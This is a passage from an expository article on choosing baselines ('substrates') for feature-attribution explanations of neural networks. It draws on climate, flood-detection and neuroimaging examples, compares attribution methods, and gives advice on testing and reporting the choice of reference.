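| Gradient, absolute values | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
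| Gradient × input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |

Brocki and Chung attribute the large gains to the extra information in the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction. The choice of zero probably helped too. Multiplying a gradient by the input estimates how the output would change if the pixel became zero, and zero was also the value that replaced pixels in both the training and the test.

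As with Counterfactual Training for language models, the results apply only to the newly trained network, and the user must choose which substrate to train with. Brocki and Chung acknowledge that many substrates are possible, and say the perturbation "should reflect the application domain".

### What an expert doesn't know

All of these approaches still require someone to decide what the explanation should compare. Knowledge of the data guides this decision but isn't sufficient, because an expert may know what absence means in the world without knowing what a network will treat as absence.

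The flood detector shows that knowledge of the data is useful but limited. A radar specialist could have predicted that the channel minimum would look like water, but probably not that the network would also classify Gaussian noise as water.

The zero map in the climate study was risky for the same reason. No year in the data had a temperature of 0 °C everywhere, so the network could have produced almost any output for it. It happened to predict about 0 °C. If it had predicted 9 °C, the scores would have added up to 6.4 °C, and the explanation would no longer have explained why the world isn't at 0 °C.

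Experts can also be wrong about which regions should matter. The high latitudes warmed strongly between the 19th century and 2022 but contributed very little to the network's prediction. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be reliable predictors. A climate scientist who chose a substrate because it made the Arctic stand out would have gotten a worse explanation of this network.

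Medicine has the same problem. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) notes that a model may need only a few brain regions to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, even if the disease affects others. A doctor who expects an explanation to highlight all the affected regions could reject a faithful one. Such a mistake is hard to correct because, as *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2023) reports, the field has no agreed way to validate explanations of this kind.

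### What to do and report now

A practitioner can start by writing a question that states both the prediction and the comparison, such as "why did the model give this patient a high risk score, compared with a healthy person of the same age?" Knowledge of the data then suggests a substrate to represent the healthy person. The practitioner can test it by giving the model an input made entirely of that substrate. If the input gets a high risk score, the substrate doesn't represent a healthy person for this model, and the explanation won't answer the question.

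Repeating the explanation with a second substrate that suits the same question but makes different assumptions also helps. For the patient, the two substrates could be the average healthy person and a sample of real healthy people. If the two explanations disagree, both belong in the report. As with the flood maps, agreement is reassuring only if the substrates put clearly different values into the model.

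Mamalakis and colleagues recommend using the same reference for all attribution methods when comparing them. This is difficult with gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use a reference of zero unless someone modifies them, so the user may not realise that the reference was a choice.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Researchers should report at least the substrate's exact values after preprocessing and whether those values depend on the features left in place. If they do, researchers should also name the estimator or generator. The substrate used to test the explanation needs a separate entry.

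The same name can refer to different perturbations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses "interventional" for replacement that breaks the links between features, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for replacement that follows the features' causal structure. A formula or a plain description avoids the confusion.

To report the climate network's scores clearly, a researcher would state that they compare 2022 with the 1850–1880 average of the same simulation, for which the network predicts 14.1 °C. The researcher would add that the Himalayas also stand out against the 2070–2100 average, but not against a map of zeros.
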